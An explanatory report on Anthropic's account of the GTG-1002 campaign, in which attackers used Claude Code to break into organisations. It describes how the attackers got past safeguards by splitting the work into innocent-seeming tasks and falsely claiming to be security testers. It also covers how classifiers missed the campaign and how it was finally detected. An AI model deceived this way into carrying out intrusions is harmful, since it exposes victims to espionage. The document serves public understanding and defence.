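# Anthropic's November 2025 report on the GTG-1002 cyber-espionage campaign

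## What did Anthropic report?

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, reported that a group of hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A handful of the attacks succeeded, and in some of those the hackers stole sensitive data. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group, which it labelled GTG-1002, worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

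Anthropic's 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), gives the fullest account and describes the operation phase by phase. Anthropic also published a shorter news post with the same title (2025) for general readers. The post originally said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but a day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. On 17 December 2025, Logan Graham testified under oath before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. Graham heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. In the printed record of the hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he explicitly states some things that the November documents mostly leave the reader to infer, such as that the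 attackers used no technique unknown to security practitioners. All three accounts come from Anthropic, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Agents, tools and what an AI company can see

In the security industry, a threat actor is the person or organization behind a malicious operation, such as a lone criminal or a government department. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines as the company's internal designation for actors it has observed abusing AI. State-sponsored espionage is the theft of information on a government's behalf. Such spies usually want to stay unnoticed and keep their access for a long time, whereas an extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to get paid.

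An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, a software tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. Anthropic's agent for programmers, Claude Code, can write and run code. It works in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, dates Claude Code's initial release to 24 February 2025 and its general release to 22 May. It had therefore been generally available for less than four months when Anthropic noticed the attacks.

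The agent also needs a way to reach other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, provides one. A programmer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that connects to an existing tool, such as a calendar or a network scanner. Any model that supports the standard can then use that tool.

Anthropic acknowledges in the report that it can see only how Claude was used. An AI company can study the requests sent to its model, the model's replies, and any results the attackers' software sends back to the model. It cannot see the victims' own records, or what the operators did by hand or with another company's model. This limit matters for the count of victims because a model can produce a false report of a successful break-in. Anthropic wrote that its investigation "validated" the successful intrusions, but did not describe how.

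### Dates, targets and victims

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Graham testified that this was within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity, so the attacks began around the start of the month. One of Anthropic's automated detection systems triggered a human investigation. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic went public about seven weeks after that. Some later documents are imprecise about the dates. For example, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a follow-up study from inside Anthropic, describes the campaign as "disrupted in November 2025", which is when Anthropic published its report.

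The report puts the number of targets at roughly 30 entities. Graham's prepared statement also gives this figure, but elsewhere refers to about 30 "systems" belonging to foreign governments and global companies. The two counts are not interchangeable, because one organisation can run many systems. The figure in the November documents is for organisations.

Anthropic itself has described the number of successful intrusions only in words such as "handful" and "a small number". The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), which drew on an interview with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, reported that as many as four succeeded. VentureBeat later reported four without the qualifier, but "as many as four" is the safer reading. The opening of CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton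 of human work* reports that the group breached at least 30 organisations, which confuses the targets with the victims.

Anthropic did not name any of the victims. It told The Wall Street Journal that the US government was not successfully breached, but declined to say whether any part of it had been targeted. At the December hearing one congressman described the campaign as an attack on American organisations, but neither the report nor the news post identifies an American victim. Guru and colleagues added in June 2026 that the group had compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets" in multiple countries. This may not be a new or more alarming category of target, since the US government's list of critical infrastructure sectors includes chemicals, finance and information technology.

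### The framework

The attackers built software, which Anthropic calls a framework, that sat between the human operators and Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that an operator entered the name of a target and clicked a button. The framework then started Claude, tracked its findings, carried results over between sessions and moved the operation from phase to phase. It gave small, separate tasks to several instances of Claude, which could work on different targets at the same time. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators falsely presented the whole operation as defensive security testing.

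The instances called tools through MCP servers. Most of these tools were open-source programs for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Typical examples are network scanners and password crackers, which anyone can download. Anthropic found little custom malware. The group had put its programming effort into connecting existing components, and Klein said the framework was the hardest part of the system to build and took the most human labour.

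The report is unclear about whether Claude planned much of the attack or mainly carried out someone else's plan. It describes Claude as the orchestrator, which split a complex attack into small tasks for other instances of Claude. The next paragraph describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose own logic kept track of the attack and determined when to move on. According to the news post, the attackers split the attack into tasks. Perhaps both did, with humans designing the general sequence and Claude dividing up each stage.

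### The six phases

The 13-page report divides a campaign into six phases, which Graham's testimony compresses into three.

1. Choosing the target. The operators picked an organisation, entered it into the framework and got past Claude's safeguards. Claude itself did very little at this stage.

2. Reconnaissance. Claude catalogued the target's systems and looked for likely weak points, with almost no guidance and on several targets in parallel. According to Klein, a human reviewed the findings before Claude went on to the next step.

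3. Finding and testing vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in software that let an outsider in. Claude identified such flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether the code would work. A human then read its findings and decided whether to go ahead with the actual break-in.

4. Gathering credentials and moving through the network. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and digital keys, worked out which systems each one opened and used them to reach further machines. The operators reviewed what it had collected and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

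5. Collecting data. Claude searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value as intelligence. A human approved the final choice of what to take.

6. Documentation. Claude kept structured notes throughout, so that the operators could resume after an interruption or hand the work to colleagues. Anthropic lists no human approval here.

The accounts of the fifth phase do not quite match. In the report's worked example of a database theft, Claude downloads the results to a "local system" and analyses them before any human review. Guru and colleagues later write that a human directed the final download to the attackers' own machine, which gives humans a larger role in the decisive step. Both accounts could be true if the "local system" was only an intermediate stop, or if the practice varied between victims, but Anthropic has not explained which.

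Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer-term use after the first round of collection. This would be normal practice for a state espionage service. The report covers this handoff in a single sentence, and Claude's logs would provide less direct evidence of it than of any other part of the story.

### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic presented the campaign as an escalation from a case it had published three months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). In that case, a cybercriminal labelled GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in government, healthcare, emergency services and religion, and threatened to publish it. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a single month. Claude Code analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes, which demanded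 between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", which means programming by telling an AI what one wants and letting it write the code.

In its November report, Anthropic distinguishes GTG-1002 from the extortion case by how much humans directed each attack. In the extortion case, people remained "very much in the loop", and the criminal began with access to the victims' networks through compromised remote connections. GTG-1002's operators stepped in much less often, even though Anthropic describes their attack as larger in scale.

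Anthropic's August report complicates this comparison. It said the criminal used Claude Code to make "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to frame the demands. Taken literally, this gives the AI a larger strategic role than the November report does, where humans kept strategy for themselves. The remaining difference is how often a human intervened, but the August case study has no figure for that. The spies had thirty targets to the extortionist's seventeen, but the extortionist may well have had more actual victims.

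### What Anthropic claimed to be first

Anthropic's claim that the campaign was a first varies between documents. In the report, Anthropic says it believes that nobody had previously documented a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The report also states, without the qualifier "we believe", that this was the first documented time an AI agent had got into confirmed high-value targets "for intelligence collection", among them government agencies and large technology companies. The news post describes the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Graham's prepared statement makes a narrower claim, that this was the first documented case of a successful and highly autonomous espionage campaign that relied on the misuse of AI models.

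The word "documented" matters in all of these claims, since another company could have seen something similar and not disclosed it. "For intelligence collection" also matters, because in the August case Claude Code had already extracted data from a defence contractor, including material under US arms-export controls. The contractor was a high-value target by most standards, but the thief wanted money.

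Graham went further when he answered questions at the hearing, saying that, to Anthropic's understanding, this was the first time sophisticated state actors had sought out and used such models. That claim is too broad, because governments' hackers were already using AI for parts of their work. The Wall Street Journal's story on the campaign mentions China-backed hackers whom the security firm Volexity had caught that summer using language models to choose targets and write phishing emails and malware. It also cites a Google report on hackers linked to the Russian government who used an AI model during an attack on Ukraine. Anthropic's stronger claim is about how many parts of a hacking operation GTG-1002 had joined together.

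Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with the other accounts in a set of 832 that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used a standard industry catalogue to count the attack techniques each account had used. GTG-1002 had used 30, against a median of 16, but dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk had used a comparable number, and several low-risk accounts had used more. They too thought the novelty was the group's use of an agent that chained the stages of an attack into one operation and made decisions as it went. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone.

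## How was Claude misled, and how was the campaign found and stopped?

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the attackers had to deceive it before it would help with a break-in. According to Anthropic, they split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, a technique researchers call decomposition, and falsely told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a security firm.

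### The two deceptions

Decomposition can hide a plan from people too. Someone organising a surprise party might ask one friend to book a room for Saturday, another to order a cake, and a colleague of the guest of honour to find out when he leaves work. Each request is ordinary, and each helper can carry it out without knowing about the party. Only someone who heard all the requests would guess the plan. GTG-1002's framework gave Claude its tasks in much the same way. According to Anthropic's full report, Claude did its parts of the attack without access to the wider malicious context.

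The second deception gave an innocent reason for tasks that still looked suspicious on their own. Anthropic's two November documents describe the lie differently. In the report, the operators claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms, while in the news post, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. The attackers may have used both versions. In a prepared statement in the hearing record of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham added that they deceived the model this way "in some instances", so decomposition alone may sometimes have been enough.

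Claude could not easily tell that the story was false because honest security testers do much the same things as attackers. They scan a network, look for flaws, exploit one and see how far they can get. In a later post about the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic wrote that such work is risky precisely because its purpose is to imitate an attack, and that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A bulletin from the US standards agency, NIST (2008), describes the usual paperwork, called rules of engagement, which sets out detailed guidelines and limits before a security test starts. Claude saw only the text and tool results in its own session. Anyone can claim to be a tester, and Claude had no way to check with the supposed client.

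At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag. But conscientious defenders would make the same request, and a model that refused them would leave the flaws in their systems for someone else to find.

The security-firm story accounts well for scanning and testing, but an honest tester would have little reason to sort a client's private data by its value as intelligence. Someone who could see the whole operation might well have stopped believing the story by that stage. The attackers kept Claude from seeing the whole operation by splitting it into separate tasks, so each deception made the other more convincing.

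### Why single checks missed the pattern

In addition to Claude's own refusals, Anthropic relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that read a model's traffic and flag or block dangerous use. Graham's statement also lists YARA rules, which security teams use to recognise malware by having a computer search for the patterns that the rules describe. Both methods can work well when the evidence is in the item being examined. But a classifier examining a single request to list the services on a network has the same problem as Claude, because a company's own administrator might send an identical request.

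Reviewing everything one customer has done would help, but Graham testified that the group had also spread the work over many accounts, which used separate instances of Claude. Even one account's full history could therefore look harmless.

One answer is to make each check stricter, which catches more fragments of an attack but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests it blocks out of caution the "safety margin", and it gave Fable 5 a larger margin than its earlier models. The other answer is to combine weak signals from many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated traffic this method caught distributed misuse about 30 percent earlier than monitors that judge one context at a time, though the advantage narrowed as ordinary traffic grew.

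### How Anthropic found the campaign

Anthropic wrote that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, so the attackers seem to have been caught because they carried on for so long. Graham did not say whether the automated system that raised the alert was a classifier or a YARA rule, or what it had picked up. An alert like this only has to catch one piece of an operation, because investigators can then search for related accounts and read their sessions together. Once they do, splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks no longer hides it.

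Representative Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether a human or software had found the attack. Graham said it was both. Luttrell then asked what would happen if AI removed the human element, since Anthropic had needed it here. Graham did not quite answer, but said he was enormously optimistic about using AI for this work. According to Anthropic's report, the company's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amounts of data the case produced.

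Magaziner asked why detection took about two weeks and how Anthropic could find similar attacks faster. Graham noted that Anthropic did ultimately detect and disrupt the campaign, and blamed the delay on the attackers' resources and methods. They had used a private network to hide the origin of their operations, broken the attack into benign-looking components, and deceived the model about its purpose. He did not say how quickly Anthropic would now catch a similar campaign.

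The two-week figure also starts from the first *confirmed* offensive activity, so it leaves out any earlier attacks that investigators could not confirm. Two weeks is a long time for an operation this fast. In the report's worked example of a database theft, Claude needed between two and six hours.

Anthropic built its training and automated checks to stop this kind of use, but they failed to prevent intrusions at a handful of organisations before the company stopped the campaign. Graham said in his prepared statement that because the operators "had to use our systems", Anthropic was still able to detect and disrupt them and to share information about the threat with the US government.

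This reply has considerable merit, because each victim could see only the attack on its own network. Anthropic could connect sessions aimed at about thirty organisations and warn some that might not have noticed anything. No AI company could have done this if the group had run a model on its own computers. Still, the argument supports monitoring only as a second line of defence, after prevention has failed. One campaign that Anthropic caught is also poor evidence of how many it misses. Anthropic's advantage may not last, either. Graham himself told Congress that many models then available could soon be able to conduct such an attack. Another witness, the security investor Michael Coates, warned that American companies would lose control over safeguards as China's own models caught up.

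### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during the ten-day investigation, so some may have stayed active while investigators were still mapping the operation. The company has not published dates for the individual intrusions, and it is unclear whether any took place in those ten days.

Banning an account only stops it from using Claude. The attackers keep any access they already have to a victim's network, and they keep their framework, which they could try to connect to another company's model. For the victims, the notices were probably more useful than the bans. Anthropic said that it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but did not explain how it decided whether to notify them.

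Anthropic also worked with the authorities and shared indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check whether the same group has attacked them. According to Graham, the recipients included other leading AI labs that have threat-sharing agreements with Anthropic. This helps guard against the group simply moving to a competitor, at least if the competitor can recognise the traces before the attackers change them.

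By the time Anthropic published its report, it had expanded its detection systems and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, though it gave no measurements of the improvement. It was still prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early and developing ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. This unfinished work was aimed at the gap that GTG-1002 had used.

### The House hearing

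On 26 November 2025, three Republican chairmen asked for testimony from Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange, which sells protection against future quantum code-breaking. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), they thought the incident showed what a well-resourced state group could do with commercially available American AI, even when the provider had strong safeguards and responded quickly. They also worried that such groups might steal encrypted data now and decrypt it years later with quantum computers, although Anthropic had reported nothing of this kind.

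The committee's announcement describes the campaign as an attack "against the U.S. company", apparently meaning Anthropic. Graham corrected this in his opening statement on 17 December, explaining that nobody had broken into Anthropic or compromised Claude's code, and that the group had misused the product as a customer might. The misunderstanding seems to have persisted, because Luttrell later asked whether the attackers might still be "sleeping inside the program", watching Anthropic fix the problem.

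Members also asked about chip exports, immigration and the electricity demand of data centres. Nobody tabled a concrete legislative proposal, as LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Anthropic did bring requests of its own, which the House Committee on Homeland Security printed in full:

- **Testing.** Congress should give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities before their release.
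- **Sharing.** AI companies and the government should have stronger channels for exchanging information about threats, like those that already exist for critical infrastructure.
- **Defence.** The government should identify the infrastructure that most needs protection, and help defenders to use AI tools.
- **Chips.** The United States should keep its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

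The request about sharing is the most relevant to GTG-1002. A warning from another lab could in principle have shortened those two weeks, and a warning from Anthropic could save others time in the same way. Testing would have helped less, because Anthropic already had a voluntary testing agreement with the center by the time of the hearing, and tests that measure what a model can do can't predict who will later lie to it.

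The request about chips rests on the same argument as Graham's reply about detection. If Chinese groups had equally good models, they would not need Claude, and Anthropic would have nothing to monitor. "We simply won't see the attacks coming", he wrote. The reasoning is sound but leaves out Anthropic's commercial interest in export controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors.

Members pressed Graham on how sharing with the government worked in practice, but his answers told them little. Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security he should thank for working with Anthropic. Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. His answer did not identify "the authorities" mentioned in Anthropic's account, but he runs a team that tests models, so it does not show that the cooperation was limited.

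### The study of 832 banned accounts

The most detailed evidence since then comes from the study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the industry catalogue of attack techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat posed by the person or group, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They added these components because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim.

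The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the study period to 56.1 percent in the last six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also studied only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in enough detail, so the rise does not establish that attackers in general became more dangerous at that rate.

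The study is more useful on what to look for. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used an unremarkable number of techniques. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so one explains about 7 percent of the variation in the other. Knowing whether someone was using an agent did not help either, since 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code. A better sign was lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Only 54 accounts had used Claude for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. The scores are Anthropic's own judgements, and its classifiers supply some of the inputs, so the maximum score is not independent evidence of how dangerous GTG-1002 was.

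Guru and colleagues concluded that detection requires looking at how an attacker chains steps. Anthropic updated its classifiers and expanded its probes, which in AI research are usually small detectors that read a model's internal activity. It also began developing signals for behaviour that the industry catalogue does not yet cover, such as long sequences of autonomous steps, or an AI changing course on its own during an attack. It was discussing with MITRE how to extend the catalogue.

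Anthropic also introduced safeguards on its most capable models that block prohibited requests, such as those to develop ransomware, as they arrive. Attackers can still get past such checks by splitting a task into requests that each look innocent enough. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to block penetration testing and exploit development in general, until it had better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Since this rule also blocks real security firms, falsely claiming to work for one should be of little use.

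The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives honest testers another way to get the access they need. Applicants submit identity details, describe their security work and attest to their security controls. Anthropic then assigns them to one of three levels of access, the highest of which involves a review in collaboration with the US government. The program therefore handles authorisation outside the conversation, because Claude could not settle it there. It also generally requires Anthropic to retain customers' data to look for misuse, though some customers with an existing exemption can avoid this.

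Attackers can get around verification by stealing a verified customer's access. Anthropic reported in September 2026 on attackers who used stolen keys to AI services. The program gives customers on its basic level until 15 December 2026 to stop using this type of key, and until then the keys expire every seven days.

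## How much did the AI do on its own, and how well?

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work became the best-known number from the campaign. The estimate is hard to interpret because Anthropic has applied the same percentage to several totals and has not published a counting method.

### 80 to 90 percent of what?

In the full report, Anthropic wrote that the AI executed about 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work", meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion, such as scanning a network or trying a stolen password, but not choosing targets or approving stages. In the report's next paragraph, Anthropic put the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which should include choosing and approving. In the news post, Anthropic wrote that the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". In the testimony that the House Committee on Homeland Security printed,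 Graham applied the figure to campaign tasks in his prepared statement and to "the work that previously required humans to do" in his spoken statement.

Claude's share of the work depends on whether the total includes human review and direction. Graham explained that the remaining 10 to 20 percent were tasks in which humans reviewed Claude's output and directed it. Those tasks are not tactical work, so if the humans did nothing else, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of all the tasks and all of the tactical work. The report's wording implies that humans also did some of the hands-on steps, but the report describes none, so Graham's version is probably closer to what Anthropic meant.

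Counting only the work that previously required humans would give a different total again. Network scanners have run without supervision for decades, so a scan that Claude started would hardly count, but deciding what to do with the results would. The day after the report came out, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that it was still unknown which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling", CyberScoop reported.

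Anthropic inferred the figure from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, not from a count of tasks. A large volume of requests shows that Claude was used heavily, but a request that produced a false result counts as much as one that opened a database. Anthropic saw only how Claude was used, so an estimate from its logs will tend to understate the human share. The figure looks like a useful but rough judgement by investigators who had read the logs, rather than a measurement.

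### Decision points and the ten-person team

Anthropic's news post says that humans had to intervene only sporadically, at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" seems to mean the attack on a single organisation. If so, thirty attacks would have needed 120 to 180 such decisions if all had been completed, but most were not. The full report lists three points where humans gave approval: the break-in, the use of stolen credentials and the theft of data. Humans also chose the target, which makes four decisions. CyberScoop counted at least four human checks in Anthropic's diagram and described the human review as constant. Both descriptions can be true, because there were few checks but each attack had to stop at them.

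A person who decides whether to break in and what to steal has a great deal of control, even if the decisions take only minutes. But the pauses for approval do not prove that Claude was unable to continue alone. Graham testified that the models "still requested approval" before certain steps, and the operators may have built the framework that way. A state espionage service might well want a human to authorise a break-in at a foreign government agency, even if its software could proceed without one. The pauses are therefore better evidence of human control than of the limits of Claude's abilities.

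Klein told CyberScoop that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. Graham gave Congress the same number as a "preliminary estimate", describing Claude's contribution as the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. One human in a group of eleven would supply about 9 percent of the labour, close to the 10 percent at the lower end of Anthropic's range. Graham offered the percentage as an illustration of the ten-person estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm that estimate. Anthropic has not published the actual number of operators. At the hearing, Luttrell spoke of AI reducing hundreds of attackers to two or three, a much larger reduction than any Anthropic had estimated.

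Klein called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but said the company had not described it as "fully automatic or fully agentic" because it needed an operator.

### Two timed examples

The full report gives the time spent by Claude and by the human operator in two worked examples. The first runs from scanning a target to the first steps inside its network, and the second is the database theft. The report gives no method or sample size for either, but these are the only published figures from which an outsider can calculate anything.

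| | Breaking in | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's time | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 6 hours |
| Human time | 2 to 10 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Human share, both at their lowest | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Human share, both at their highest | 4.0% | 5.3% |

The human share is the human minutes divided by the total minutes, so the first entry is 2 out of 62. Pairing the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other assumes that a longer job for Claude also meant a longer review. Without that assumption, the human share could be from about 1 to 14 percent.

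By this measure Claude did around 95 to 97 percent of the work, more than Anthropic claimed. Counting steps gives a lower share. The break-in example lists five tasks for Claude and two actions for the human, who reviews the findings and approves the attack, so Claude's share is 5 out of 7, or 71 percent. But the report also divides Claude's five tasks into 14 smaller steps, and counting those instead raises its share to 14 out of 16, or 87.5 percent. The same example can therefore support figures from 71 to 97 percent, depending on the unit.

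Time spent is a poor measure of how much of the work the AI did. Claude presumably spent some of its hours waiting for scanners and other tools to finish, and ten minutes of an experienced operator's judgement may matter more than an hour of cataloguing.

The bigger omission from the 80 to 90 percent figure is the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest and most human-intensive part of the system. No one has published how long that took. Suppose, for illustration, that two people spent a month on it, or about 320 hours. Spread over thirty targets, that is nearly 11 hours each, slightly more than Claude's longest times in the two examples combined. The human share of the work on a target would then be about half. It would fall again if the group reused the framework on hundreds of targets, since most of the building work is done only once, and that prospect is a good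 reason to worry about such a framework.

### The corrected speed

On 14 November, Anthropic corrected the request rate in its report from thousands per second to often several per second. At three requests per second, three thousand requests take about 17 minutes, rather than about a second at the rate first stated.

Anthropic's main argument from speed still holds after the correction. A person chatting with a model cannot send it several requests every second for long, so software must have been sending them. The report goes further and says that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". But the tempo does not show how much Claude decided for itself, because a script working through a fixed list of instructions could produce the same speed. The requests also came from several instances of Claude working in parallel, so the pace of any single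 one may have been unremarkable.

Some criticism relied on the mistake too. Within a day of the report, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, asked in an SC Media column, *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, how the group had paid for thousands of requests per second and how such traffic had escaped notice at first. At the corrected speed of several requests per second, the question about money is much weaker. Such traffic is also much easier to overlook, but the question about detection remains.

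Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out. Anthropic regarded this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information, not writing explanations for a human to read. The imbalance supports the claim that Claude was reading large amounts of material. But summarising long documents for a human would produce the same imbalance, and Claude did write summary reports for the operators.

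### Hallucinations and the cost of checking

Claude also hallucinated, meaning that it presented false statements as fact. According to Anthropic's accounts, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, presented publicly available information as an important discovery, and reported success when it had failed.

The accounts differ on how often Claude exaggerated or invented results. The full report says Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The news post uses "occasionally" for both problems, saying that Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials" or passed off public information as secret. A month later, Graham testified that the models "frequently hallucinated", and he counted false credentials among the hallucinations. He may have been merging the report's two categories, or Anthropic may have revised its view. Without a count of errors,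 readers cannot tell how often Claude's claims were false.

The three kinds of error would have taken the operators different amounts of time to catch. A false password is quick to catch, because software can try it and the login will fail. A false report of success may come to light at the next step, when the claimed access turns out not to exist. Public information presented as secret is harder to catch, since someone has to know the subject or look it up. The November documents do not discuss the opposite mistake, where Claude overlooks a real weakness or valuable file, and the operators would have had trouble noticing it.

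Errors matter more in a long chain of actions. If each step were right 90 percent of the time and nobody checked, ten steps would all be right only about 35 percent of the time. Human review can stop an early error from spoiling later steps, but it takes some of the labour that the AI was supposed to save. Graham told Congress that operators had to spend more time "carefully validating all claimed results", which limited the operation's effectiveness.

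This is hard to reconcile with the timed examples, where a human reviews hours of Claude's work in as little as two minutes. Software could have done some of the checking, since the report says the attackers' tools could automatically confirm whether an attempt to exploit a flaw had worked. Otherwise, the operators either did much of their checking outside the minutes Anthropic counted or did not check very carefully. Bell's column points out the same tension between the claimed autonomy and the fabricated results.

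### The sceptics' case

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had oversold the campaign. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get what they wanted from the models 90 percent of the time while everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense.

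The 80 to 90 percent figure is the share of the work the AI did, not its success rate, and a model can do most of the work while doing much of it badly. The attackers evidently got some nonsense from the model too, but they had a framework that someone typing into a chat window does not. Researchers at New York University also got useful results from a similar framework, according to CyberScoop. They built it earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Tentler's scepticism is still sensible, because Anthropic was describing the power of its own product, but his comparison does not show that its account is false.

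Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the attackers were not "inventing something new". Anthropic agrees with him about the techniques, as Graham's testimony showed, but bases its case on speed and scale.

A year later there is much better evidence on whether speed and scale are enough to matter. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that attack frameworks built on language models don't change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target, but do let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each. It also says that CISA had responded to numerous incidents across US government bodies and critical infrastructure. *AI Attacks on OT*, a review of recent findings by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly judged that the tools gave a typical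 attacker no new capability and were currently noisy enough to detect. The review also cites a Microsoft report on a China-aligned group that used one of these frameworks to try to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group had privileged access to cloud systems within three hours of first contact.

The methods were old, as Beaumont said, but Anthropic was right that old methods could become more dangerous. These later attacks used different software, so they are not evidence of how autonomous GTG-1002 was.

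According to Ars Technica, many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attack tools. They argued that such tools are useful but did not greatly increase what hackers could do or how severe their attacks were. The comparison works well for the individual steps, since Claude was running tools of this sort. But a Metasploit user normally reads the result of one attempt and picks the next, whereas an agent can do both. Anthropic's report leaves unclear how much of the sequence Claude chose and how much the framework had fixed in advance, and the importance of this difference in GTG-1002's case depends on that.

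Bell put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 percent, taking a "handful" to mean three to five of the thirty targets. The Wall Street Journal's "as many as four" would make it at most 13 percent. Ars Technica asked what use the automation was if so few attacks worked, and whether traditional methods would have done better. Nobody knows whether they would have, because there is no figure for a human team attacking the same organisations. Bell allowed that the failures might reflect good defences as well as the limits of AI.

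The attackers may also have cared less about their success rate than about results per person. Suppose Anthropic's estimate is right, and one operator with Claude did the work of ten people and broke into four organisations. A conventional team of ten would have managed only three per person even if it had broken into all thirty targets. This comparison leaves out the work of building the framework and is only as reliable as the ten-person estimate, but it shows why an attack with a low success rate can still be efficient. Failed attempts do make it harder for spies to stay hidden, since each one gives defenders another chance to notice them.

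### Full autonomy in late 2026

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that hallucination "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". Thirteen months later, hallucination no longer prevented them, at least in a test environment. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run that finished. The network, Zero Energy, had stronger security than the institute's earlier one, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

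In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra were given a single goal, to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. No operator reviewed their findings between stages.

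The conditions were favourable in several ways:

- **Safeguards.** The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what an ordinary customer could get them to do.
- **Defenders.** The network had automated protection but no security team watching and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore cannot show whether a model could avoid detection on a live network.
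- **Starting access.** A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. They had no login credentials, but in effect began as though an attacker already had a foothold.
- **The network itself.** Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that it was small, had no cloud services or real users, and ran without one of the usual Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation.

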